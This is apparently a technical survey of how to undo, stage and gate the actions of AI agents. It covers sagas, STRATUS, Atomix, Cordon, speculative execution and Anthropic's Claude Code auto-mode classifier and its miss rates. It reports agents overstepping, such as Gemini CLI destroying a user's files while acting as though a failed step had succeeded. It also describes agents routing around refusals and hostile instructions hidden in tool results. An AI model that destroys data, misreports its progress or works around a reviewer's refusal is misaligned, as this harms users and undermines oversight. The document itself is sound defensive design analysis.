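A model may also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave models the correct key and a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Luna's errors are a reason to let ordinary software attach the key. When Li used software to do this and every service accepted keys, 99% of runs completed the task without duplicating anything.

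### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas for groups of language-model agents. In its main example, agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. After the user approves the plan, the system makes five bookings in order, each paired with a cancellation. It records the bookings, what each agent did and why, and how the bookings depend on one another. If a booking fails, the system cancels those already made and the agents revise the affected part of the plan. Separate agents check the results, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to find its own mistakes.

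Chang and Geng's tests of SagaLLM provide little evidence about compensation. They used four scheduling problems, with models available in March 2025, and nobody had to cancel a real booking. In one problem, a traffic jam disrupts the plans of friends travelling to a wedding. DeepSeek R1 responded with a new plan in which a driver set off for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Errors like this are a reason to keep a log of completed actions outside the model's context, since an agent can't work out what to reverse if it has lost track of what it did. But Chang and Geng don't report how often SagaLLM itself succeeded.

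Perera and colleagues measured this using a modified version of the published code, which they had to repair first. In their hardest task, the agent had to book separate flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed every time. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but the results provide no evidence that a stronger model makes compensation reliable.

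SagaLLM also showed that compensation can become excessive. With no limit on its effort, the system went through ten rounds of replanning on an unsolvable scheduling problem and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. These were simulated, but at $50 each they would have cost $1.7 million. An operator should therefore limit how much an agent can spend on reversing its own work.

### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

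A saga starts reversing when a step fails. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that also reverses steps that succeed but do harm. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services without waiting for an engineer. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. The system measures the severity of the fault before and after each attempt:

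μ = *w*₁ × (active alerts) + *w*₂ × (broken service commitments) + *w*₃ × (unhealthy machines)

The weights *w* are all positive, and a total crash counts as infinitely severe. If severity μ is no higher after the repair than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise it undoes the whole attempt and can try something else. Chen and colleagues call this rule Transactional No-Regression. In one of their examples, an agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state.

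The rule allows a repair to make things worse for a while. Moving programs off a failing machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, and STRATUS keeps the result. Chen and colleagues describe the intermediate values as hidden because the other agents don't act on them. Customers may still notice the temporary worsening, just as outsiders can see the intermediate steps of a saga.

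STRATUS records each change on a stack, along with the earlier state of whatever was changed. An "undo agent" then works down from the top, restoring each item. Despite its name, it follows a fixed procedure and makes no decisions. This method is closer to restoration than to compensation. It suits Kubernetes, the software that STRATUS operates, because Kubernetes stores a description of how each part of a system should be set up and adjusts the parts to match. STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or outside systems.

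They tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures. The table shows how many problems each version solved.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 (69%) | 9 (50%) |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 (23%) | 9 (50%) |
| One attempt only | 2 (15%) | 2 (11%) |

On AIOpsLab, extra attempts helped little unless STRATUS first cleared away the effects of the failed ones. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. Chen and colleagues found that restarting the affected programs was enough to clear the alert in eight of the 18 problems, so the agent had less need to make riskier changes that it might have had to undo. The value of undo therefore seems to depend on how much damage a failed attempt leaves.

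Later results with a newer model are less clear. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with STRATUS, tested STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90 problems, 34 of them from AIOpsLab and ITBench. STRATUS fixed 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate of any agent tested, which the paper attributes to its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, using the same model, fixed 75.6%. With unrelated minor faults added as a distraction, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. The paper didn't test STRATUS with undo turned off, so the contribution of undo is unknown.

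### Who should devise the repair

Kang and colleagues contrast STRATUS, which reverses actions from its stack, with SagaLLM, which has a language model write the compensating actions when it sets up a task. RAC combines the two approaches. It records every tool call in a log and looks for a compensation supplied by the agent's developer or the tool's author. For example, a flight-booking tool's author can add a note naming the matching cancellation tool. RAC uses a language model only if neither has supplied one.

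A tool's author is usually the best person to specify how to compensate for the tool's actions, since they know what it does and have to write the instructions only once. The system also has to save the details needed for the compensation, such as a flight's confirmation number.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless operations, such as printing text on the screen, have no opposite, and stopping for each of them would make the system unusable. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC could report a complete rollback after an agent had emailed the wrong customer. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is safer here because it treats an unlabelled tool as irreversible. A developer could avoid most of the needless interruptions this causes by labelling harmless tools as such.

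If a model proposes the compensation before the task begins, a developer can test it on a copy, as GoEx can. But a model that writes it just after making a mistake may not understand what went wrong. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case in which Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then destroyed the user's files by "moving" them one by one to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in that folder. Vanlightly would not want an agent in that state to attempt a repair, and thinks separate systems may have to handle recovery.

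That is a good reason not to rely on the agent's memory, but it doesn't rule out using a model. The strongest models in Li's tests almost always avoided a duplicate when a simple check could show them what had happened. STRATUS divides the work sensibly. Ordinary code reverses the failed attempt from a record, and a model then decides what to try next. Some compensations, such as an apology to a customer, still require judgment. A person can write those, or a model can, using the log and the current state of the system instead of the original agent's account.

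### Refunds, chargebacks and the law

Banks and legislatures also provide compensation, and an agent's operator can choose payment methods that offer it. If a customer disputes a card payment, the card's issuer may be able to take the money back from the merchant through a *chargeback*. Chargebacks mostly cover fraud, billing errors and goods that never arrive or aren't as described. They are less suited to an agent's mistakes, because the customer gave the agent the card and the merchant supplied what the agent ordered.

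In the European Union, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, even if nobody is at fault. This right doesn't cover hotel rooms or car hire for specific dates, so a travel agent like the one described above would have to rely on each company's own terms.

Bank transfers offer much less protection than card payments. Under Article 4A of the US Uniform Commercial Code, which governs wire transfers, a sender generally can't cancel a payment once the recipient's bank has accepted it. Some mistakes, including duplicate payments, are exceptions, but the bank normally has to agree to the cancellation. An operator therefore has more ways to recover the money if its agent pays by card than if it pays by wire.

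Section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets a person avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent" if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, someone might type "11" instead of "1" when booking hotel rooms through an automated system that never asks for confirmation. On learning of the error, the person must promptly tell the hotel and take reasonable steps to return anything received, and must not have benefited from it. The hotel can't remove this right through its terms and conditions.

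The section gives companies a reason to build a confirmation step into their agents, since a customer who had a chance to correct the error can't use this rule. But it protects only individuals, and only from their own errors. If a traveller's agent books eleven rooms by mistake, the error is the software's, so the outcome depends on the hotel's terms and the ordinary law of mistake, and the traveller may have to pay for all eleven.

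## Drafts, dry runs and delayed release

*Staging* means preparing an action's effect and holding it back until a person or a program approves it. For example, an agent can compare hotels, choose dates and fill in a booking form without affecting anyone else, and only submitting the form commits the traveller. If the agent has mistakenly entered eleven rooms, the order is easiest to correct before the hotel receives it. Staging moves the irreversible step later, so the agent does most of its work while the operator can still easily discard all of it. It doesn't make the booking itself any easier to reverse.

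Staging also reduces the need to choose between checking requests beforehand and checking results afterwards, because a reviewer can check a staged email in its finished form before it reaches anyone.

### Five ways to hold an action back

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What the preview can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Email draft | The recipients, the text and the attachments | Whether the facts are right, and who belongs to a mailing list in the address line |
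| Pull request, a proposed change to shared code | Every line the agent changed, and often the results of automatic tests | How the code behaves with real users, or together with changes that others have made since |
| Infrastructure plan | The servers, databases and settings that a tool will create, change or delete | Details that the cloud provider assigns only on creation, and changes made after the plan |
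| Dry run | The tool's own forecast of what it would do | Anything the tool's author left out of the forecast |
| Send delay | The finished message, until the delay ends | The same as for a draft, and the whole message if nobody looks in time |

A preview shows the action but not necessarily the reasons for it. If the agent in the customer-records example had saved its forty emails as drafts, the company could have caught the false merge before disclosing anyone's address. But each draft would have contained one name and one plausible address, with no mention of a second woman. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to see the two original records next to the draft.

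A reviewer can also miss a crucial change that the preview shows. Terraform, a widely used program for setting up cloud servers and databases from a written description, lists its planned changes before making them. If it can't change a setting on an existing database, it may plan to delete the database and create a new one. The plan includes the deletion, but a reviewer may overlook that line among two hundred harmless ones. A plan can also go out of date. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if its record of the setup has changed since the plan was made, but it may not detect changes someone made by hand in the cloud provider's control panel.

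The accuracy of a dry run depends on the code that performs it. The command-line tool for Kubernetes offers two kinds. One prints the request it would send. The other sends the request to the server, which runs its usual checks but saves nothing, so only this kind can reveal that the server would refuse the change. For tools with no dry run, a developer can build a simulator. *Gecko* (2026) describes one that checks an agent's proposed calls and returns simulated responses, so that the agent can correct the calls before making real ones. This improved several models' results on benchmarks, but simulated responses can't show current facts such as whether a hotel is full.

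Some drafts have effects of their own. Opening a pull request on a public project publishes the proposed code at once and usually notifies the project's maintainers. If the agent has left a password in the code, closing the request doesn't make the password secret again.

The main difference between a draft and a delayed message is that the delayed message goes out even if nobody reviews it. Gmail's "undo send" gives people up to 30 seconds, which suits someone who notices a mistake just after sending. An agent's reviewer may check the queue only once an hour, and would then see fewer than 1% of messages during a 30-second undo window. Seeing all of them would require a delay of at least an hour, which is too long for a login code or a reply to a waiting customer. Short delays are therefore better suited to automatic checks that finish in seconds.

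### The output commit problem

Designers of fault-tolerant computers faced a problem similar to the one Gray solved by holding real actions until the commit. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes systems in which several programs exchange messages and regularly save their state. If one program crashes, it restarts from a saved state, but restarting can't erase a character that has already been printed or recover money that a cash machine has paid out.

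Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and its computer crashes before saving a record of the withdrawal. The computer restarts from an earlier state, in which the $100 is still in the customer's account. To prevent this, the system must make sure before it pays that it can recover the state in which it decided to pay, whatever fails later. This requirement is known as the *output commit problem*. Elnozahy and colleagues model the outside world as a program that can't roll back or take part in recovery, so the system has to hold every message to it until the system can recover the state that produced the message.

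Messages inside the system are easier to undo because the receiver can roll back too, but one rollback can then force others. In the worst case, known as the domino effect, every program returns to its starting state. Groups of agents can have the same problem. If one agent drafts a price list and another uses it to draft fifty quotations, withdrawing the price list means withdrawing the quotations too, which is easy only while they are still drafts.

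Holding outputs delays them and can slow the rest of the system. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel's *Manetho* released outputs quickly and added little overhead to normal operation, but it required a complex recovery procedure.

Crash recovery only requires that a system can restore its earlier state, but an agent's state must also be correct. If an agent mistakenly merges two women's records, the company could log every detail of the merge, recover it all after a power cut, and still email one woman's address to a stranger. Before releasing an agent's output, an operator therefore needs to know that the work behind it is finished and that the output is acceptable.

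### How Atomix decides when to release an effect

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, concentrate on whether the work is finished. Their program, Atomix, sits between an agent and its tools. A short piece of code for each tool, called an adapter, declares what a call reads or changes and which class its effect belongs to. There are three main classes:

- *Reversible* effects, such as database edits and refundable bookings, happen immediately. Atomix compensates for them if the task fails.
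- *Bufferable* effects, such as changes to local files, wait in a private area until the commit.
- *Irreversible* effects, such as emails and bank transfers, also wait. The agent receives a reply saying that the call is in a queue, and the adapter makes the real call only at the commit.

Suppose the customer-records agent handles each pair of records as one transaction, consisting of a merge and an email. The transaction goes through five steps:

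1. *Execute.* The agent reads both records and merges them. The merge takes effect at once, while Atomix holds the email and notes everything the agent has read or changed.
2. *Seal.* When every call has finished, the software that runs the agent declares the transaction complete. If anything tries to add to it afterwards, Atomix aborts it. Without this step, Atomix might release the email and then learn that a later part of the same job had failed.
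3. *Wait.* Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive.
4. *Check.* If another transaction has changed a record since the agent read it, Atomix aborts this one and schedules another attempt using the new data. A developer can add further checks here.
5. *Commit.* Atomix releases the email and accepts the merge as final.

The third step depends on a marker for each resource, called its *frontier*. A transaction *T* may commit only when

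frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

*R*(*T*) is everything the transaction read or might change, and *e*(*T*) is its place in the order of transactions. Suppose the merge is transaction 9 and another agent is correcting the same customer's address in transaction 7. The frontier of the customer's record can't reach 9 until every earlier transaction that touches the record has finished, so the email waits until the correction commits or aborts. If it commits, the merge relied on an outdated address and has to start again. Transactions for other customers don't have to wait.

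If the transaction aborts, Atomix discards the held email and compensates for the merge, working backwards as in a saga. It then reports any effect it couldn't clean up.

Outsiders can see reversible effects before the commit, as they can with the steps of a saga. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this in order to work with existing services, which have no way to keep a change private.

### What the Atomix tests found

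Mohammadi and colleagues first tested how well Atomix recovers from faults. GPT-4.1 attempted 30 simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a reply lost after the tool had already acted. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray changes or duplicates, compared with 0% to 7% for most alternatives.

The exception was checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs it again. It achieved 53%, one task fewer than Atomix, and the two also tied statistically in a longer test with a lower fault rate. The researchers chose the 30% fault rate to strain the systems, not to imitate real services, and they tested their own simplified versions of the alternatives. The result is good evidence for having some way to recover, but not for choosing Atomix over checkpoint replay.

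The difference between the two was much clearer in a second test. The agent prepared messages that should not be sent, with 100 attempts for each of five reasons: a tool had failed, the data had changed, a check had rejected the transaction, time had run out, or the system had chosen a different plan.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
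| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Separate "try", "confirm" and "cancel" steps for each tool | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method in the comparison also released all 500 valid messages, so the zeros don't come from blocking everything. Checkpoint replay did badly because repeating a call sent its message again. But two older methods matched Atomix once the researchers had set them up for email, which suggests that holding the message matters most. Atomix's advantage over them is convenience, since it needs about 17 lines of code for each tool, compared with roughly 50 for the separate steps and 30 for the locks and log.

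Atomix also kept agents from interfering with one another. When four simulated agents worked on the same retail orders, they made about five conflicting changes per run without protection and none with Atomix. Locking the whole workflow also prevented the conflicts, but it made agents wait even when they were working on unrelated orders.

None of this shows whether a message is appropriate. In a separate test, Atomix committed all 22 transactions that broke the task's rules. It blocked all 22 after the researchers added a check for those rules.

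### Cordon and checking a whole task

The design in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) centres on a check of this kind. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault and prepares a Slack message for the on-call engineers. Each step is reasonable by itself, but if the key gets into the summary, the message will disclose it.

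Cordon writes the agent's changes to local files to *shadow state*, a private version of the workspace that the agent can read back but nobody else can see. It puts messages and other external actions in an *outbox*, where each entry records the destination, the content, the permission for it and the earlier results it came from. Cordon can therefore trace the Slack message back through the summary to the log containing the key, even if the summary reworded the log.

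When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the whole task before any of it takes effect:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *Cₜ*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Task *T* may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints *Cₜ*, its external effects *E* are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its local writes *W* and deletions *D*. The constraints are the user's intentions, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy at the time of the commit. If the user has withdrawn an instruction in the meantime, the task can no longer commit.

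Checking the prepared effects also helps with tools that can run any command. In one test case, a routine-looking helper command adds a line to the settings that control remote access to the computer. In another, a cleanup command stays inside its permitted folder but deletes a very large number of files. Either problem would be hard to recognise from the request alone. Cordon runs the command in the shadow state, detects which files it has changed or deleted, and discards the changes.

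Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that break a policy if nothing stops them. An unprotected agent broke policy in all 45. Defences adapted from existing methods, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners, stopped 14 violations beforehand, missed 26 and detected the other 5 too late. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

The gap probably overstates Cordon's advantage in practice. The researchers built the workflows themselves, around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover. They used one language model and tested adaptations of the competing defences, not the real products. The 45 cases combine nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, so each kind of defence faced only five cases. Each also worked alone, and a company that ran several together might have stopped more than 14.

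Cordon did not noticeably impair ordinary work. With it, the agent's score rose from 87.5% to 90% on part of one standard benchmark and stayed at 100% on part of another. On the 45 risky workflows, the average task took 31 seconds with Cordon and every request approved automatically, compared with 26 seconds without Cordon. The difference would be much larger if requests had to wait for a human reviewer.

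Shadow state also made failed work easy to discard. In 15 trials with a deliberately bad step, Cordon removed all the changes and the task could resume every time. Git's reset command left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could never resume. When Git's cleanup command was added, the task could resume in 12 of the 15 trials. It couldn't in the other three because Git still didn't restore some file permissions.

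### Acting provisionally to save time

Staging usually adds delay, but a private workspace can also save time. If nobody sees an action until the commit, the system can start it before anyone knows whether the agent will need it, and discard the result if it isn't needed. Engineers call this *speculative execution*, and processors have long used it.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents, which spend much of their time waiting for tests and other programs to finish. During the wait, a smaller model predicts the main model's next action, and the system runs that action in a private copy of the files. If the main model then issues the same action, the system checks that the files the action read haven't changed, that its output is usable and that its changes still apply. If so, the agent gets the result without waiting for the full run. Otherwise the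 system discards the copy and runs the action normally.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Time spent in tools | Speed-up | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 35% | 1.31 times | 1.54 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 | 40% | 1.35 times | 1.67 times |
| SWE-Marathon | 18 | 24% | 1.27 times | 1.32 times |

The share of time *f* that the agent spends in tools limits the possible speedup. Even if the system hid all of that time, the agent would be only 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, because the main model still has to run. At 35%, that is 1/0.65, or about 1.54. For an agent that spends 4% of its time in tools, the limit is about 1.04.

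The agent solved an average of 41.7% of the SWE-bench tasks both with and without speculation. Yu and colleagues also examined 4,010 records of the commit check and found no case where the system had accepted a result it should have rejected. The main drawback is that each second saved takes about 2.1 seconds of speculative computation.

Speculation works only for effects that the system can discard. TomasuLLM never speculatively runs actions that are irreversible or whose effects it can't trace. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a similar system that excludes effects a sandbox can't contain. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes an even stricter design, which runs tools early only if they just read information and holds every tool that writes until it receives a final confirmation signal.

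A system could instead run a risky action early whenever it is confident in its guess. *SPECMEM* (2026) compares the two policies in a simulation with 400 calls per run. Relying on confidence reduced the harm from wrong irreversible actions but didn't eliminate it. Holding every call with a declared irreversible effect eliminated it by definition. This delayed about 41 calls per run that would have been correct, while about 214 safe calls still ran early. That trade-off seems worthwhile if the declarations are right.

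*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) saves more time by skipping some of the main model's decisions. Its system learns common sequences of actions from past runs, and a small model carries out such a sequence in a separate copy of the environment. If the main model chooses the same first action, the system can accept the remaining steps without calling the main model for each one. Hand-written rules exclude irreversible and unknown actions in AppWorld, one of the paper's two benchmarks.

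In simulated telecom support, speculating without confirming every step cut the average time per task by 18.59% compared with working step by step, and accuracy stayed at 99.52%. In AppWorld, it cut the time by 44.9%, but the number of completed tasks fell from 70 to 68 out of 168. Ordinary speculation, which confirms every step, cut the time there by 40.4% without reducing the number of completed tasks, so accepting unconfirmed steps added relatively little. The faster versions used three graphics processors instead of one.

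### Placeholder replies

An agent that gets a placeholder instead of a real reply may treat the action as done and, for example, tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the refund is still waiting for approval. The placeholder should make clear that nothing has happened yet. The placeholder in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) includes an identifier for the pending approval and an estimated waiting time. The agent can work on something else or tell the user about the delay, and the system notifies it once someone decides. The system also saves the complete call so that the agent can't change the details between approval and execution.

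Some tasks can't be fully staged because a later step needs a real response to an earlier one. An agent can't send a customer a tracking number until the shop has accepted the order and supplied one, so the operator has to release the order first and can no longer discard the order and the email together. Some services let the agent get a real response before the user fully commits. If an airline will hold a seat for a day, for example, the agent gets a reference number to work with before the traveller has to pay. Conversations are harder to stage because each message depends on the answer to the last one, so an agent negotiating a price by email can prepare only one message at a time.

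### Drafts that go out of date

The longer an action waits, the more likely the facts behind it are to change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) points out that an approval can go out of date before the agent acts. A manager might approve a payment in the morning, and the supplier might cancel the invoice before the payment leaves in the afternoon. The paper also notes that a call can pass its checks and report success while making a change that nobody approved. It therefore proposes comparing the outcome with the approval before the agent continues. This can catch an unexpected database change early, but it is too late to stop a message that has already been sent.

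Atomix catches stale actions simply by cancelling them whenever the underlying record has changed, but many changes don't matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to put a checked copy of some data into use. The copy is still fit for use if an auditor adds a note to the record, but not if a later check of the data fails. Both events change the record's version number, so a rule based on version numbers blocks the action in both cases. A rule based on whether the copy is still eligible blocks it only when the later check fails, but someone has to work out in advance which conditions matter for each action.

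Drafts also pile up when an agent writes them faster than a reviewer can check them. If the agent writes 40 emails a day and the reviewer gets through 30, there will be 200 unsent emails after 20 working days, and a new one will wait almost seven working days for review. By then many will be wrong or pointless. An expiry date helps because a lapsed draft does no direct harm, although the customer still gets no answer. An operator using Atomix also needs a time limit, because a transaction that never finishes would hold up every later transaction on the same record. The next section discusses whether a hurried reviewer notices anything wrong.

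### Leaks at the moment of release

Releasing several effects together can fail partway through. Suppose the company approves all 40 customer emails and the mail server fails after sending 25. Nobody can recall those 25, and some of the other 15 may never go out. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that software like Atomix can't prevent this, because ordinary web services and mail servers have no shared way to commit at the same instant. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects were released and which weren't.

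The order of release also matters. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) shows how a system can receive two actions in one order and release them in another. If an agent means to publish a new price and then announce it, but the announcement goes out first, customers may order at the old price, and correcting the page afterwards doesn't settle what they owe.

The most serious weakness is that Atomix depends on effects being classified correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the message in their test, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid messages instead of holding them. In another test, they introduced errors in the adapters' lists of the records an action touches. Listing too many records only made other work wait, but listing too few led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials.

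Such mistakes are likely to be common, judging by how often Waghmare and Sufi's labels failed to match the later review. Their scheme would hold every effect whose class is unknown, which reduces the risk but doesn't help when nobody realises that a tool for updating customer records also emails the customers.

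## Confirmation gates and who should answer them

Staging holds an action back until a person or program decides at a confirmation gate whether to release it. An operator building a gate has to decide which actions stop there, who answers, what the approver sees, and what the agent does if the approver refuses or doesn't reply.

### How a gate works

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. Fixed rules block actions the operator never allows, other rules let low-risk actions through, and the rest go to a person. The paper sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do.

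Many approval requests show a command but not its effect. A prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, yet approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the action went through automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative.

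*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain description of the action, a colour showing how easily someone could undo it, the agent's reasons, and a way to edit the action as well as approve or reject it. A colour is a start, but it can't show when an undo window closes or which part of a mixed action is permanent. For the customer-records clean-up, a fuller request might look like this:

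| Part of the request | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Merge 40 pairs of records, then email 40 customers |
| Targets | Each customer's name and email address |
| Effect | Each email discloses the street address now on file |
| Undo | The company can restore the records for 60 days; nobody can recall the emails |
| Evidence | Both original records, side by side |
| Choices | Approve all, approve some, edit, or reject |
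| If nobody answers | The records stay unmerged and the emails stay unsent |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action, so the request includes the original records.

Putting all forty merges in one request also saves the reviewer thirty-nine interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a system that groups related operations this way while keeping each one visible. Codex users can instead approve a type of action for a whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. That saves more time, but the approval also covers actions the user hasn't seen.

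After a refusal, an agent may try to get the same result another way. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex discourages this when an automatic reviewer refuses a request. The agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to work around the refusal. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer also checks the retry.

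If nobody answers a confirmation request, the safest default is usually to leave the action undone. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code denies an action when its automatic checker returns no verdict. Waiting can also do harm, as when an intruder is copying a server, so an operator may want to authorise a few protective actions in advance.

### Why approval rates reveal little

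In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests stop paying close attention to them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are careless. If 2% of an agent's actions are errors, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 98%. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

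Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided prompts by either turning off permission checks at some point or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A gate that prompts too often can therefore leave users less protected than one that prompts less often.

Some systems learn from past approvals which approval requests they can skip. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system trained on them may treat careless approvals as considered preferences.

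### The test with 1,053 testers

In a more direct measurement published by Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, the automatic checker in Claude Code.

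The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse as prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

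Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default in its own product, and had reached its conclusion before releasing the data. The blogger Simon Willison reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu had already told an audience that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

The design has weaknesses too. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode in this test, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These weaknesses probably can't explain a gap between 14% and 89%, but the study is poor evidence of how often a careful engineer would stop a command aimed at their own database.

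If the testers' rate held in practice, it would undermine the case for human gates even on irreversible actions. The earlier cost model used a 20% miss rate for reviewers. With 2% of actions wrong and $200 lost on each irreversible error, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents 54 cents of expected loss per action, barely more than the 50 cents that half a minute of review costs. At a 5% catch rate, the benefit falls to 20 cents. A three-second click-through costs only about five cents, so the gate may still pay for itself, but it prevents very little. An automatic check that catches 89% of errors prevents $3.56 of expected loss per action and costs two cents.

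Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each one. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### How automatic reviewers decide

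Auto mode relies on a *classifier*, in this case a second language model that decides whether to allow or block a proposed action. It is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan. Anthropic describes the order of decisions:

1. The user's own rules settle some calls immediately. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any program, such as one that permits every Python command.
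2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly go ahead without the classifier. There are exceptions for certain protected files.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

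Anthropic lets project edits through because people can review them with version control. That protects the user only if someone has saved the earlier version of each file.

The classifier makes two passes. In the March tests, the quick first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. The slower second pass rechecked only what the first had flagged. It cut false alarms to 0.4%, from about 850 calls to 40, but raised the share of missed actions to the 17% mentioned earlier. That figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In a separate test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out.

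In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't agreed to a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Under the current rules, the user's approval must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent will overwrite.

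The classifier also considers reversibility, and by default it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. When a command could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Labels often miss this distinction, since a command that is harmless in a clean folder can destroy a day's work in another.

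The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations and usually not the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. Without this information, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job the agent is about to cancel if the command contains only a job number.

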